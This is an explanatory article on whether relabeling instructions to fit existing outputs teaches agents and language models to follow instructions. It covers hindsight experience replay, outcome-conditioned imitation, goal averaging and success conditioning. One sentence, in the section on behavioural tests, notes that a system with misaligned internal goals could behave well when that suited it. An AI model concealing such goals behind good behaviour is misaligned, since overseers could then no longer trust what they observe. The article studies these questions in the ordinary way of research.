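# Does relabeling instructions to fit existing outputs teach models to follow instructions?

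## What is instruction relabeling, and what would count as following an instruction?

Instruction relabeling makes training data for artificial agents and language models by keeping an existing output and replacing its instruction with one that the output satisfies. *Spinning Straw into Gold* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives a household example. Its agent, a language model acting in a text simulation of a home, receives the goal "cool some cup and put it in cabinet". The agent takes a mug from the coffee machine and puts it in the fridge, but never completes the goal. A second, larger language model then reads the record of the attempt and writes an instruction that the agent did complete, which is to put a mug in the fridge. The agent then trains on the failed attempt as a successful demonstration of this different task.

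Relabeling is appealing because failures are plentiful and expert demonstrations are expensive, but it is less clear that it teaches an agent to follow instructions. The agent put the mug in the fridge while failing at a different task, and the instruction to put it there was written afterwards. Training on such records might teach a model to do what its instructions ask, or only to reproduce what past outputs looked like when a given result occurred.

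### The basic terms

A policy is a rule, here usually a neural network, that gives the probability of each action in each situation. For a language model, the situation is the text so far and an action is the next token (a word or part of one). In *The Wisdom of Hindsight Makes Language Models Better Instruction Followers*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023) treat the instruction as the goal and the model as the policy for reaching it. The behavior policy is the policy, or mixture of policies, that produced the training data. A trajectory is the sequence of observations and actions in one attempt at a task.

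The commanded goal is the goal in the original instruction. The achieved goal is what the trajectory brought about. Relabeling replaces the commanded goal with the achieved goal. The program, model or person that writes the new instruction is called the relabeler, and it makes mistakes. Li and colleagues checked 200 relabeled records by hand and found 20 wrong. One wrong label described putting a cool tomato in the fridge, but the agent had cooled the tomato without leaving it there.

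A reward is a numerical score for what happens at a step, and reinforcement learning adjusts a policy to collect more reward over a whole attempt. Supervised fine-tuning takes a model that has already had some training and raises the probability it gives to the outputs in a set of example pairs, with no need for a reward.

### Three uses of the idea

The oldest use of relabeling is in training simulated agents to reach a place or move an object. Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Hindsight Experience Replay*, compare a failed attempt to a hockey shot that misses the net on the right. The shot would have scored if the net had been further to the right, so the record of it still contains information about how to hit that spot. Ghosh, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Reach Goals via Iterated Supervised Learning*, treat every trajectory as a successful demonstration of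 how to reach the state in which it ended.

The label can also be a score. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Decision Transformer*, trained a model to predict each action from the situation and the total reward that followed, and then prompted it with a high total. The total is a fairly limited instruction ("act so as to earn this much"), but nobody has to write the labels because the record already contains the rewards.

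With text, the output may never have been a response to an instruction. Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation*, took passages from the web, had a model write an instruction that each passage would answer, and fine-tuned a model to produce the passage from the instruction. As when a failed attempt is relabeled, the instruction was written to fit an existing output, but there was no earlier instruction to replace.

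### Two hypotheses about what the model learns

One hypothesis is that the model shows goal-directed compliance, choosing actions because they make the instructed result likely. The other is that it performs outcome-conditioned imitation, reproducing the actions that the behavior policy tended to take when that result followed. Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, express imitation as the question "in my experience what action do I typically take next", assuming the desired outcome will happen. Eysenbach, Udatha and colleagues (2022), in *Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal*, describe a gap between a prediction objective and a control objective. Training maximizes the probability of the recorded action given the outcome, whereas the user wants to maximize the probability of the outcome.

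The two hypotheses predict the same actions on much of the training data. In a deterministic world, a sequence of actions that once put the mug in the fridge will put it there again from the same starting state, so copying those actions works as well as choosing actions for their outcome. Paster and colleagues point out that most standard benchmarks for learning from recorded data are deterministic or nearly so, which hides the difference.

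A model's behavior can also match its instruction because the scene reveals the task, in which case even a model that ignores the instruction appears to follow it. *LangForce* (Lian, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared a robot model trained on camera images alone with one that also received instructions, using LIBERO, a simulated benchmark of tasks such as putting a bowl in a drawer. In three of LIBERO's four groups of tasks, each scene had only one task, and the image-only model succeeded in 86.0 to 99.6 percent of attempts, compared with 92.0 to 98.8 percent for the instructed model. In the fourth group, one scene had several tasks, and the image-only model succeeded in only 9.8 percent of attempts, compared with 97.4 percent for the instructed model.

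Those were ordinary demonstrations with their original instructions, but the explanation carries over to relabeled data. Write o for the observation, ℓ for the instruction and a for the action. What the instruction adds about the action, once the observation is known, is the conditional mutual information I(a; ℓ | o), and it obeys

I(a; ℓ | o) ≤ H(ℓ | o),

where H(ℓ | o) measures how uncertain the instruction remains to someone who has seen the scene. If a cabinet in view always means "open the cabinet", the right-hand side is zero, and a model that disregards the words loses nothing in training.

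Glossop, Chen and colleagues (2025) encountered this problem with relabeled data in *CAST*. They had a model write hindsight instructions for recorded robot journeys, then trained a navigation policy on the results. The policy steered competently but largely ignored language. It could manage "move between the rows of chairs", which mostly requires avoiding collisions, but struggled to approach a named object. A second policy, also trained on alternative instructions for the same views with matching synthetic actions, succeeded about twice as often. Inaccurate labels may have been part of the problem, since they also weaken the link between language and action, and human judges found only about 60 percent of the hindsight instructions accurate. The alternative instructions were not much better, though, at about 70 percent.

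The hypotheses also lead to different predictions when success depends partly on luck. Suppose an agent makes 100 attempts at "put the mug in the fridge". In 20 of them it puts the mug there itself and always succeeds. In the other 80 it leaves the mug on the counter, and in half of those a housemate puts the mug in the fridge. Relabeling keeps the instruction on the 60 successes and changes it to "leave the mug on the counter" on the 40 failures. Of the 60 records that still carry the fridge instruction, 40 show the agent leaving the mug on the counter. A perfect imitator given that instruction would therefore leave the mug on the counter two-thirds of the time. If the housemate still put it away in half of those cases, the mug would reach the fridge in about 67 percent of attempts. A goal-directed agent would put it there every time. Since 67 percent is still higher than the behavior policy's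 60 percent, an improvement over the starting model isn't enough to tell which hypothesis is correct.

### Four tests

Four tests can distinguish between them and serve here as the working definition of following an instruction. The examples are set in the same kitchen.

| Test | Passing | Failing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Success on commanded goals | The instruction is "put the mug in the fridge", and the mug nearly always gets there | The mug usually stays on the counter |
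| Sensitivity to a changed instruction | In the same kitchen the instruction becomes "put the plate in the fridge", and the agent moves the plate | The agent moves the mug again |
| Preference for actions that cause the result over those that merely preceded it | The agent puts the mug in the fridge itself | The agent leaves the mug out, as most records with that result show |
| Success on instructions unlike those in training | After training on one object at a time, the agent carries out "put the plate in the fridge, then the mug" | The agent moves one object and stops |

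Papers usually report success on commanded goals, but this figure is easy to misread. In *When Vision Overrides Language*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) ran trained robot models on LIBERO with the instruction deleted. One of them, OpenVLA-OFT, still completed 69.1 percent of the tasks, compared with 97.1 percent with the instruction. The researchers then asked for other feasible tasks in the same scenes. The best of the three main models, π0.5, completed the new task in 13.2 percent of attempts and carried out the old training task instead in 60.9 percent.

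Low success on a new task could mean that the robot lacks the skill. To check, Fang and colleagues removed the old task's object from one set of scenes and kept the new instructions the same. Average success doubled from 20 to 40 percent, so the familiar object caused some of the failures, though inability could still explain many of the rest. Because these models had also trained on ordinary demonstrations, the results don't establish whether relabeling works, but they do show why success and sensitivity need separate tests.

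Sensitivity does not establish goal-directed compliance either. The imitator in the mug example is sensitive, since it leaves the mug every time under "leave the mug on the counter" and only two times in three under the fridge instruction. But it does not reliably act to bring about the instructed result, because its records count the housemate's work as a success for doing nothing. *Shaking the foundations* (2021) describes a related confusion in which models that predict the next action from a record treat their own actions as evidence about the task. Suppose a demonstrator knew which cupboard held the mugs and always walked straight to it. In those records, walking to a cupboard is good evidence that the mugs are inside. A model that copies the walk without that knowledge would be wrong to treat its own walk as the same kind of evidence. The paper's remedy is to treat the model's own actions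 as interventions, so that it learns about the task only from their effects.

Unfamiliar instructions can differ from the training instructions a little or a lot. Naming a new object in a known sentence is a small change, and combining known tasks in a new way is a larger one. Asking for a higher score than any in the data is a different kind of change. A result on this test means little unless we know how the new instructions differ from the old ones.

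All four tests concern behavior, so they cannot establish what a model intends. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons for caution about judging goals from behavior alone. Consistent failure may reflect weak capability, and a system with misaligned internal goals could behave well when doing so was useful to it. The paper tested a language model agent that had to find its way across a grid. When the grid contained a useless key, the agent reached its destination in 98.9 percent of trials and picked up the key in 17 percent. An observer cannot tell from the route whether the key was a goal, a habit or a misreading of the task. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) likewise treats goal-directedness and capability as separate quantities.

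Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, go further and argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. One of their examples is a mouse that ends up in a black hole whichever way it turns, so wandering at random and pursuing a goal look identical. They also ask how an observer could tell wanting cheese from wanting a more specific kind of cheese. These problems are serious when the goal is unknown. They matter less here because the instruction states the goal and the tests only compare two predictions about what the agent will do. The black hole example does show, however, that a test is informative only where the agent's choice of action changes the result.

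### Imitating relabeled data, or learning values from it

There are two ways to train on a relabeled record, and people often credit the results of one to the other. Imitation treats the recorded actions as correct for the new instruction and raises their probability. Reinforcement learning recomputes the rewards for the new instruction and uses them to estimate Q-values, the expected future reward after taking a given action in a given state. The policy then favors the actions with the highest estimates. Ghosh and colleagues draw this contrast between their imitation method and earlier methods.

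Andrychowicz and colleagues replay every attempt under its original goal as well as under the substituted ones. In the mug log, the 40 failures would therefore stay in the data as attempts at "put the mug in the fridge" that earned no reward. From the original records alone, a learner that averages the reward for each action would estimate that leaving the mug out works half the time and that putting it in the fridge always works, so it would choose the fridge. The imitator draws on the same 100 attempts, but those 40 never appear under the fridge instruction, so it cannot learn that leaving the mug out fails half the time.

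The two are easy to confuse because they share vocabulary. Li and colleagues, who relabeled the mug in the fridge, name Hindsight Experience Replay as their inspiration but train by supervised fine-tuning. Zhang and colleagues also adopt its relabeling strategy for language models but drop the value estimates. Good results for Hindsight Experience Replay are evidence about reinforcement learning with substituted goals, but they don't show what imitating the same records would produce.

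## What policy does a model learn by imitating relabeled data?

An exact formula describes the policy a model would learn if it had unlimited relabeled data and fitted it perfectly. Real training falls short of this, but the ideal case shows which failures more data or a larger network could fix.

### The formula

Let β(a | s) be the probability that the behavior policy takes action a in situation s, and let g be the achieved goal that the relabeler writes on a record. Imitation trains the model to predict the recorded action from the situation and the achieved goal. A perfect fit reproduces the conditional probability of the action given both, which Bayes' rule expands:

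π(a | s, g) = β(a | s) × P(g | s, a) / P(g | s).

The term P(g | s, a) is the chance that g comes about if the behavior policy takes action a and then carries on as usual. This is a Q-value. If reaching g earns a reward of 1 and anything else earns 0, the expected future reward after action a is exactly this chance. Eysenbach and colleagues prove the same equivalence for goals that the agent may reach at any later time, with sooner arrivals counting for more. Since the denominator is the same for every action, the learned policy is the behavior policy reweighted by Q-values:

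π(a | s, g) ∝ β(a | s) × Q(s, a, g).

In the mug log, putting the mug in the fridge gets a weight of 0.2 × 1 = 0.2, and leaving it out gets 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. These weights give the same one-third to two-thirds split as counting the records.

Imitation uses Q-values without estimating them. A goal-directed agent would pick the action with the highest Q-value, whereas the imitator in effect multiplies each action's Q-value by how often the behavior policy took that action. The imitator can therefore give a common, mediocre action a higher probability than a rare, excellent one, and it gives zero probability to any action the behavior policy never takes.

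This reweighting cannot lower the success rate at a single decision. The behavior policy succeeds with probability E[Q], the average Q-value of its own actions. The reweighted policy succeeds with probability E[Q²]/E[Q], which is at least as large because the mean of a square is never below the square of the mean. In the mug log, the success rate rises from 60 percent to 0.4/0.6, or 67 percent. Eysenbach and colleagues extend the result to tasks with many decisions, showing that the learned policy earns at least as much reward for goal g as the behavior policy did. They also note that the comparison is uneven, because the learned policy receives a goal and the behavior policy, β(a | s), does not.

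### Averaging over commanded goals

An agent that collects data usually has a commanded goal while it does so. Write β(a | s, c) for its policy when the commanded goal is c. Relabeling throws c away, so the behavior policy in the formula is an average over all the goals the agent was pursuing when it came to situation s:

β(a | s) = Σ P(c | s) × β(a | s, c), summing over c.

Eysenbach and colleagues split each round of relabeling and imitation into two steps. The averaging step merges the agent's policies for different goals into one policy, and the improvement step reweights the merged policy by the Q-values for the goal on the label. The improvement step never lowers performance, but the averaging step can lower it by more than the improvement step raises it.

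A small example shows how. An agent has two actions and two possible goals, A and B, and users command each goal equally often. Action 1 yields A with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4, and action 2 does the reverse. The agent is already good at its job and picks the better action 90 percent of the time. In 1,000 attempts, the expected counts are:

| Commanded goal | Action | Attempts | Ended in A | Ended in B |
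| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1 | 450 | 270 | 180 |
| A | 2 | 50 | 20 | 30 |
| B | 1 | 50 | 30 | 20 |
| B | 2 | 450 | 180 | 270 |

The agent achieves its commanded goal in 580 attempts, or 58 percent. Always choosing the better action would give 60 percent, and choosing at random would give 50 percent.

After relabeling, 500 records carry the label A. Action 1 appears in 300 of them and action 2 in 200, so an agent that imitates them perfectly takes action 1 only 60 percent of the time when told to achieve A. Its success rate is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52 percent, which means it has lost nearly all of its skill even though every label is true.

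The relabeled failures cause the damage. Of the 500 records labeled A, 210 were failed attempts at B, and 180 of those show action 2. Action 2 was a sensible choice for achieving B, but it is now labeled as a way to achieve A. Imitating these records lowers accuracy from the agent's 90 percent to 60 percent, which is the reliability of the actions. With two symmetric goals like these, relabeling does harm whenever the actions' reliability is lower than the agent's accuracy.

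The loss disappears if each action always produces its own outcome. Every record labeled A then shows action 1, including the 50 in which the agent was supposed to achieve B and chose the wrong action. Relabeling turns those mistakes into correct demonstrations, as its advocates hope. When asked for A, the imitator always takes action 1 and succeeds in 100 percent of attempts, up from 90 percent.

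In *On the Convergence and Stability of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning, Goal-Conditioned Supervised Learning*, Štrupl, Szehr and colleagues (2025) prove that, in a deterministic world with finitely many states and actions, one round of relabeling and perfect imitation produces an optimal policy for the goals and situations that arise, provided the starting policy gives every action a nonzero probability. They also show that in worlds close enough to deterministic, the success rate stays close to optimal after any finite number of rounds. In random worlds, though, they found cases where a tiny change in the probabilities changes the success rate abruptly.

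Repeating the procedure doesn't improve the two-goal agent. Its average policy is still an even split between the two actions, so every further round gives 52 percent again. The result is worse if users command A nine times as often as B. The average policy then takes action 1 in 82 percent of attempts, and the imitator succeeds about 45 percent of the time when commanded to achieve B, compared with 50 percent for choosing actions at random. Each further round on fresh data lowers that 45 percent toward 40 percent, the lowest success rate any policy could have.

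Eysenbach and colleagues proved that all three kinds of failure can occur. In some environments the learned policy falls short of the best one, in some it does worse than the agent that collected the data, and in some every additional round makes it worse. Their counterexample has one situation, two equally likely goals and an action chosen from a continuous range, and a single round reduces the agent's reward by about 13 percent. The problem lies in the distributions themselves, so a more powerful network or a larger dataset would only make the model fit the wrong policy more closely.

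Averaging mixes only goals that bring the agent to the same situations, and it does harm only when those goals call for different actions there. If they call for similar actions, pooling the data can even help by making estimates less noisy. Eysenbach and colleagues expect the harmful case to be more common when starting points vary, the range of goals is wide and the dynamics are random.

### Undoing the average

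Their corrected algorithm, normalized outcome-conditioned behavioral cloning, trains a second policy on the same data without showing it the goal. This policy, π_N(a | s), learns the average behavior. By the formula above, dividing the goal-conditioned policy by it leaves something proportional to the Q-value. The algorithm then multiplies the agent's original policy for the commanded goal by that ratio:

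new policy(a | s, g) ∝ β(a | s, g) × π(a | s, g) / π_N(a | s).

In the two-goal example with equally frequent commands, the ratio for goal A is 0.6/0.5 = 1.2 for action 1 and 0.4/0.5 = 0.8 for action 2. Multiplying these by the agent's original probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 gives 1.08 and 0.08. After normalizing, the new policy takes action 1 in 93 percent of attempts and succeeds in 58.6 percent, up slightly from 58 percent. Repeated rounds now lead toward 60 percent, and the method still uses all 1,000 records.

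This correction alone does not give a proof when a task takes several steps. The ratio recovers the Q-values of the average policy, so it measures how likely an action is to lead to g if an agent with some other goal might take over afterwards. For example, opening the fridge rarely leads to a mug in the fridge if the agent usually goes on to fetch the milk. Eysenbach and colleagues limit this error with a filter. A record collected under one goal can serve as an example of another only if the agent would have been almost equally likely to produce it under either goal, meaning that the ratio of the two probabilities is between 1 − ε and 1 + ε.

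With that filter, and assuming finitely many states, actions and goals and a perfect fit in every round, they prove that the policy ends up within 2γε/(1 − γ)² of the best achievable value. Here γ is the discount factor, which sets how much less a later reward counts than an earlier one. The bound is weak because the multiplier on ε is 19,800 at the common setting of γ = 0.99. Since values lie between 0 and 1, the bound is informative only if ε is below about 0.00005, and few relabeled failures would pass so strict a filter. The main experiments left the filter out, so their results are evidence for the division but not for the full algorithm. In a separate test of the filter on one navigation task, discarding records did not hurt performance.

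The experiments fit the theory fairly well. On a problem with three actions and three goals, repeated relabeling found the best policy for one goal but left the policies for the other two worse than they started. The normalized version found the best policy for all three. In a small navigation task with one goal commanded nine times as often as the other, ordinary relabeling learned a near-optimal route only to the common goal, while the normalized version learned one to each.

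Eysenbach and colleagues then tested normalizing on five simulated tasks that Ghosh and colleagues had used, such as pushing a puck and opening a door. The median improvement on the original tasks was only 3 percent. It rose to 149 percent when the data came from an agent that took a deliberately inferior action 95 percent of the time, and to 62 percent when the commanded goals came from a narrower, skewed range. They designed both changes to make averaging matter, so the large improvements show that the predicted failure can occur in larger tasks, not that it is common. The small improvement on the original tasks suggests that those tasks hardly test for it.

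Frans, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Guidance Is a Controllable Policy Improvement Operator*, keep the average but strengthen the improvement step. They also train one policy with the goal and one without, and at run time they exaggerate the difference between the two. This samples from β(a | s) × Q(s, a, g)^w, where w = 1 is ordinary imitation. With w = 3, the two-goal imitator would choose the better action 77 percent of the time and succeed in 55.4 percent of attempts, which is more than the 52 percent from ordinary imitation but less than the 58 percent the agent began with.

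In tests on 24 simulated navigation and manipulation tasks, the model with w = 3 had a higher average success rate than the same kind of model with w = 1 on 17 tasks and a lower one on three. Many of the differences were small, but success at moving a single cube using camera images rose from 13 to 37 percent. Ordinary imitation had therefore left much of the information about Q-values unused. The theoretical guarantee covers only improvement over the policy without a goal, the same lopsided comparison as before.

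### When imitating successes cannot hurt

Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, reaches a seemingly opposite conclusion, proving that a simpler procedure never lowers the success rate if the imitation is exact. The procedure collects attempts from one behavior policy, keeps those that meet one fixed criterion of success, and imitates them. Russo summarizes the rule as "learn to act as you would have, given that you eventually succeeded".

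The formula is the one above, with a single goal. Russo's contribution is to identify what it optimizes. Many reinforcement learning methods look for the largest improvement within a trust region, a limit on how far the new policy may move from the old one. Russo shows that imitating successes solves a problem of this type exactly. It maximizes a first-order estimate of the improvement, which ignores how the new policy changes the situations that the agent meets. The limit uses the χ² divergence,

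χ²(π ‖ β) = Σ (π(a | s) − β(a | s))² / β(a | s), summing over actions.

Dividing by β(a | s) heavily penalizes raising the probability of a rare action. Suppose one action always works, but the behavior policy tries it only once in a thousand attempts and succeeds 10 percent of the time overall. One round of imitation raises that action's probability to only 1 percent.

In most trust-region methods an engineer sets the size of the region, but here the data determine it through a quantity Russo calls action-influence. This is the variance of the Q-values across the behavior policy's actions, divided by the square of their mean. Action-influence is larger the more the choice of action affects success, and zero if the choice has no effect. At every state, it equals both the χ² divergence between the new and old policies and the expected relative gain from changing the policy for that one decision.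 In the mug log, all three equal one-ninth, the relative gain from 60 to 67 percent.

Imitating successes barely changes the policy when success hardly depends on the action. Russo gives an example with two actions that succeed with probabilities 0.495 and 0.505 and are chosen equally often. The worse action accounts for 49.5 percent of the successes and the better one for 50.5 percent. Copying these successes raises the success rate from 50 to 50.005 percent, whereas always taking the better action would raise it to 50.5 percent. Imitation closes only 1 percent of the gap, even with enough data to tell which action is better.

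The identity also suggests that a developer could estimate how much a model has improved, without running new attempts, by measuring how far it has moved from its original policy on the successful attempts. This works only if the model has fitted the data well, since a badly fitted model can move far from its original policy without improving. Russo leaves open how this estimate behaves in realistic training.

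Russo's theorem does not contradict the 2022 result, because the two papers compare the learned policy with different starting points. Both results hold for the two-goal agent. The policy behind the pooled data splits evenly between the actions and achieves goal A 50 percent of the time. Imitation raises this to 52 percent, as Russo's theorem requires. Eysenbach and colleagues compare the same 52 percent with the 58 percent the agent achieved when users commanded A. Pooling the goals had already lowered the success rate from 58 to 50 percent before the improvement step.

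Guaranteeing a success rate of at least 58 percent requires keeping the commands separate. Of the 500 attempts commanded to achieve A, 290 succeeded, and 270 of those show action 1. Copying only the 290 successes gives action 1 a probability of 93 percent and a success rate of 58.6 percent, the same as the normalized method. Štrupl and colleagues prove in general that relabeling everything introduces a sum over commanded goals, whereas keeping only the attempts that met their own command leaves a pure reweighting by Q-values. They note that this uses far fewer samples and slows learning. In the example, it discards 420 of the 1,000 records, all of them failures that relabeling was meant to use.

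A user who cares about only one goal can avoid the trade-off by commanding only that goal. Eysenbach and colleagues show that, if every update is exact, alternating between imitation and new attempts at that goal then reaches the best policy. In this idealized setting, relabeling failures with goals that nobody will command has the same effect as discarding them.

### What repetition adds

Russo left open whether repeated imitation of successes would eventually find the best policy. Brun and Sun (2026), in *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization*, prove that under mild conditions it converges to the best policy that uses only actions the initial policy sometimes takes. Convergence may take many rounds. If two actions have success rates of 0.495 and 0.505, each round multiplies the odds of choosing the better one by about 1.02, so reaching a 99 percent chance of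 choosing it takes about 230 rounds, whereas a method that compared the two rates directly would need only one. For longer tasks, Brun and Sun's upper limit on the number of rounds can grow very steeply with the accuracy required, although they note that typical problems may converge faster.

Each round needs fresh attempts from the updated policy. *Learning Quality-Controllable Robot Policies with Iterative Hindsight Relabeling* (2026) tested this with a robot policy that takes a quality level as an instruction, always asking for the best level. It compared running the initial policy 1,800 times without retraining to running 300 attempts in each of six rounds, with relabeling and retraining between rounds. None of the initial policy's successful attempts was as smooth as the median attempt in the final round. Asking for the best level only drew on the best behavior already in the data, so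 the policy had to train on new attempts before the same request produced better behavior.

Repetition also brings imitation closer to reinforcement learning. Russo shows that if an agent collects new data after every small update, imitating its successes is the same as REINFORCE, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, except for step size. This result applies to successes under a fixed criterion, not to relabeled failures pooled across goals, which can leave the two-goal agent at 52 percent forever.

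### Text with exact labels

The problems in these examples come mostly from randomness in the result of an action. When a model writes text, there is often no such randomness, because each action simply appends a token. Russo uses language models as his example of a deterministic environment.

Suppose a program counts the sentences in each answer y to a question x and writes the label "answer in three sentences" on exactly those answers that have three. Applied to whole answers, the formula becomes

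P(y | x, label) = β(y | x) / P(label | x) if y has three sentences, and 0 otherwise.

A model that sampled from this distribution perfectly would always write three sentences, even if requests about length had no effect on the model that produced the data. Averaging over the original instructions can't change that, because it only shifts probability among answers that already satisfy the label.

More than one label can fit an answer. A three-sentence answer might also be polite and mention Paris, and the relabeler may record only one of these facts. The relabeler's choices then affect which three-sentence answers the model learns to give. If it mentions length only when an answer is unusually short, the model will learn to respond to "three sentences" with short sentences. But as long as the relabeler never writes a false label, every answer that violates the instruction still has zero probability.

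The case for relabeling as a way to teach compliance is strongest when the text alone determines whether an instruction was followed, as with "answer in three sentences." Outcome-conditioned imitation and goal-directed compliance should have the same success rate on such instructions, so a high score doesn't distinguish them. This argument no longer applies when something outside the text affects the outcome. Success at "Write a reply that persuades the customer" depends on the customer, and the success of an agent that calls a website depends on what the website returns.

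An answer can also satisfy the label without being good. In *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models*, Kim, Thonet and colleagues (2024) show that, of all the distributions that always satisfy the constraint, this same distribution is the closest to the original model's. They measure closeness by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. So if 30 percent of the three-sentence answers in the data contain a factual error, 30 percent of the new ones will too.

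Averaging over outputs that share a label can also lower their quality. Suppose a dataset has 400 three-sentence answers, of which 100 came from requests for three sentences and 300 came from requests for a detailed explanation but broke off early. Labeling all 400 as three-sentence answers is accurate. However, a model that imitated this data perfectly would, when asked for three sentences, follow the instruction every time but give a broken-off explanation three times out of four.

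If a trained model violates an instruction whose label is an exact function of the text, the cause must be wrong labels, limited data or a poor fit. If one label in ten is wrong, the rate Li and colleagues found in their household records, a perfect imitator would miss one instruction in ten on average. The pattern of errors also matters. Russo's analysis of imperfect success criteria implies that imitation still helps at a given decision if the actions more likely to earn the label are also more likely to actually satisfy it. If the relabeler errs so systematically that this correlation turns negative, imitation does harm.

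The model has few examples of rare labels, so it must generalize from similar instructions. For a label that never occurs, the formula is undefined, and the model's behavior depends on how it generalizes.

Small errors of fit add up over a long answer. Let D be the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the trained model from the exact distribution, measured over whole answers. D equals the model's average training loss minus the lowest possible loss. A result of Kim and colleagues implies that the model satisfies the constraint in at least a fraction e^(−D) of its answers. With an excess loss of 0.001 per token, D reaches 0.5 over 500 tokens, and the guaranteed minimum is 61 percent. Actual compliance could be much higher, since the errors may have nothing to do with the constraint.

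Some of this error cannot be removed. Fine-tuning never brings a token's probability to exactly zero, so a violation always remains possible. Kim and colleagues also prove a limit that holds if P ≠ NP, the standard conjecture that some problems have solutions that are easy to check but hard to find. Suppose a model writes a hard puzzle followed by a proposed solution, and the constraint is that the solution be correct. A program can check this quickly, so the labels can all be exact. But to match the conditional distribution token by token, the model would have to avoid writing any puzzle that has no solution, and no ordinary language model could recognize such puzzles quickly in general, however much relabeled data it trained on. Kim and colleagues instead train an approximate model and discard its outputs until one passes the check.

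## Do simulated agents learn to reach goals from relabeled attempts?

Simulated agents can learn to reach goals from relabeled attempts, sometimes with no other data. How well they learn depends on the training method, and researchers have compared imitation with Q-learning on the same simulated tasks. The goals are usually physical states, such as a position for a box. A line of code can then relabel each attempt by recording where the box went, so wrong labels are not a concern.

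### Hindsight Experience Replay

Andrychowicz and colleagues designed Hindsight Experience Replay for tasks where the agent receives a reward of −1 at every step until it reaches the goal, and 0 once it does. An agent that starts with random movements almost never reaches the goal, so nearly every reward is −1 and it has little to learn from. In one of their examples, an agent flips one bit per step and must turn one random string of bits into another. With 40 bits, there are about a trillion possible strings. A standard Q-learning algorithm solved the task for strings of up to 13 bits, and the same algorithm with relabeling solved it for up to 50.

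Suppose a robot arm has to push a box to point G but leaves it at point B. The method then works as follows:

1. The agent stores every step of the attempt with the goal G and its reward, which is −1 throughout.
2. It picks a position that the box reached later in the attempt, such as B, and stores a second copy of the steps with B as the goal.
3. It recomputes the rewards on the second copy. Steps that leave the box at B now earn 0, and the others still earn −1.
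4. It draws random steps from both sets of copies and moves its estimate Q(s, a, g) toward r + γQ(s′, a′, g). Here r is the reward, s′ is the next situation and a′ is the action that the policy would take there.
5. It adjusts the policy toward actions with higher Q-values and makes new attempts.

The second copy is valid because the goal affects which actions the agent chooses but not what those actions do to the box. With these rewards, a Q-value is a discounted count of the steps left. With the paper's discount factor of γ = 0.98, an action that reaches the goal on the tenth step has a Q-value of about −8.3, and one that never leads there has a Q-value of −50.

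The main experiments used a simulated robot arm with three tasks: pushing a box, hitting a puck so that it slides to a target out of reach, and lifting a box to a point in the air. Without relabeling, the learning algorithm solved none of them. Adding a bonus for visiting unfamiliar states led to some progress, but only on sliding. With relabeling, the agent solved all three almost perfectly. On a physical robot, the lifting policy succeeded in two of five trials at first, and in all five after the researchers retrained it with noisy observations.

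The lifting result depended on starting half the training attempts with the box already in the gripper. Nair, McGrew and colleagues (2017) left out this head start in *Overcoming Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Demonstrations*, and Hindsight Experience Replay failed every time. If the gripper never lifts the box, relabeling produces no goals in the air, and so no examples of successful lifting. Andrychowicz and colleagues later found that they could drop the head start if they placed some of the commanded goals on the table.

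### Why failures under the original goal still matter

Andrychowicz and colleagues also varied the number of substitute goals per step. Four or eight worked best, so a fifth or a ninth of the stored data, respectively, kept the original goal. Performance fell with more than eight, which they attribute to the shrinking share of data with the original goal.

A failed attempt at G can help the agent reach G later. Suppose the arm pushed the box from its starting point to M before going wrong, and in a different attempt the box went from M to G. The update in step 4 sets the value of the push to M at −1 plus the discounted value of having the box at M when the goal is G. The second attempt provides that discounted value, so the first only needs to show that the push leads to M. An imitator is never trained on that push as an example for G, because relabeling replaces the first attempt's goal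 with places it reached. It would have to generalize from examples with other goals.

The failed copies also correct overestimates, just as the 40 failures in the mug log kept a Q-learner from overrating the counter.

Relabeling helped even when every attempt had the same commanded goal, G. Exact imitation would have gained nothing from those relabeled failures. Relabeling probably helped because one neural network handles all the goals, so practice at pushing the box to another location, B, also improves its estimates for G.

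### Imitation without a Q-function

Ghosh and colleagues removed the Q-function. Their algorithm, goal-conditioned supervised learning (GCSL), samples a goal and runs the current policy for T steps. It treats every later state in the attempt as a goal that the earlier actions reached, and trains the policy to predict those actions from the state and the relabeled goal. It then repeats this with the new policy. One 50-step attempt yields 1,225 training examples, and the algorithm keeps all examples from earlier rounds.

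Their first theorem is a lower bound on the success rate:

J(π) ≥ J_GCSL(π) − 4T(T − 1)α² + C.

J(π) is the probability that policy π is at the commanded goal on the last step. J_GCSL(π) is the log-probability that π gives to the recorded actions when conditioned on the achieved goal, summed over each attempt and averaged across attempts. α is the largest total variation distance between π and the policy that collected the data, and C does not depend on π. The proof assumes that one policy collected all the data and that relabeling uses only the final state.

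The bound is weak for long tasks. At T = 50, the penalty is 9,800α², so once α is above about 0.01, the penalty exceeds 1, the highest possible success rate. A lower bound can also rise while the success rate falls, so the theorem is compatible with the counterexamples of Eysenbach and colleagues. Ghosh and colleagues show that the slack due to relabeling disappears if the agent rarely fails or if its failures resemble its successes, but neither is true of the two-goal agent.

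Their second theorem covers the same deterministic case as the result of Štrupl and colleagues but allows for an imperfect fit. If the trained policy is within ε of the perfect imitator in every situation, its success rate over T steps is within εT of the best possible. Even an ε of 0.01 could lower the success rate by up to 50 percentage points over 50 steps.

In practice, their agent takes the most probable action instead of sampling from the policy. This can hide the damage from averaging over commanded goals. The two-goal imitator gives action 1 a probability of 60 percent when asked for A, so always taking the most probable action raises its success rate from 52 to 60 percent, the best possible. In the mug log, the same rule lowers the success rate to 50 percent, because the most common action among the fridge records is leaving the mug on the counter and the agent would do that every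 time.

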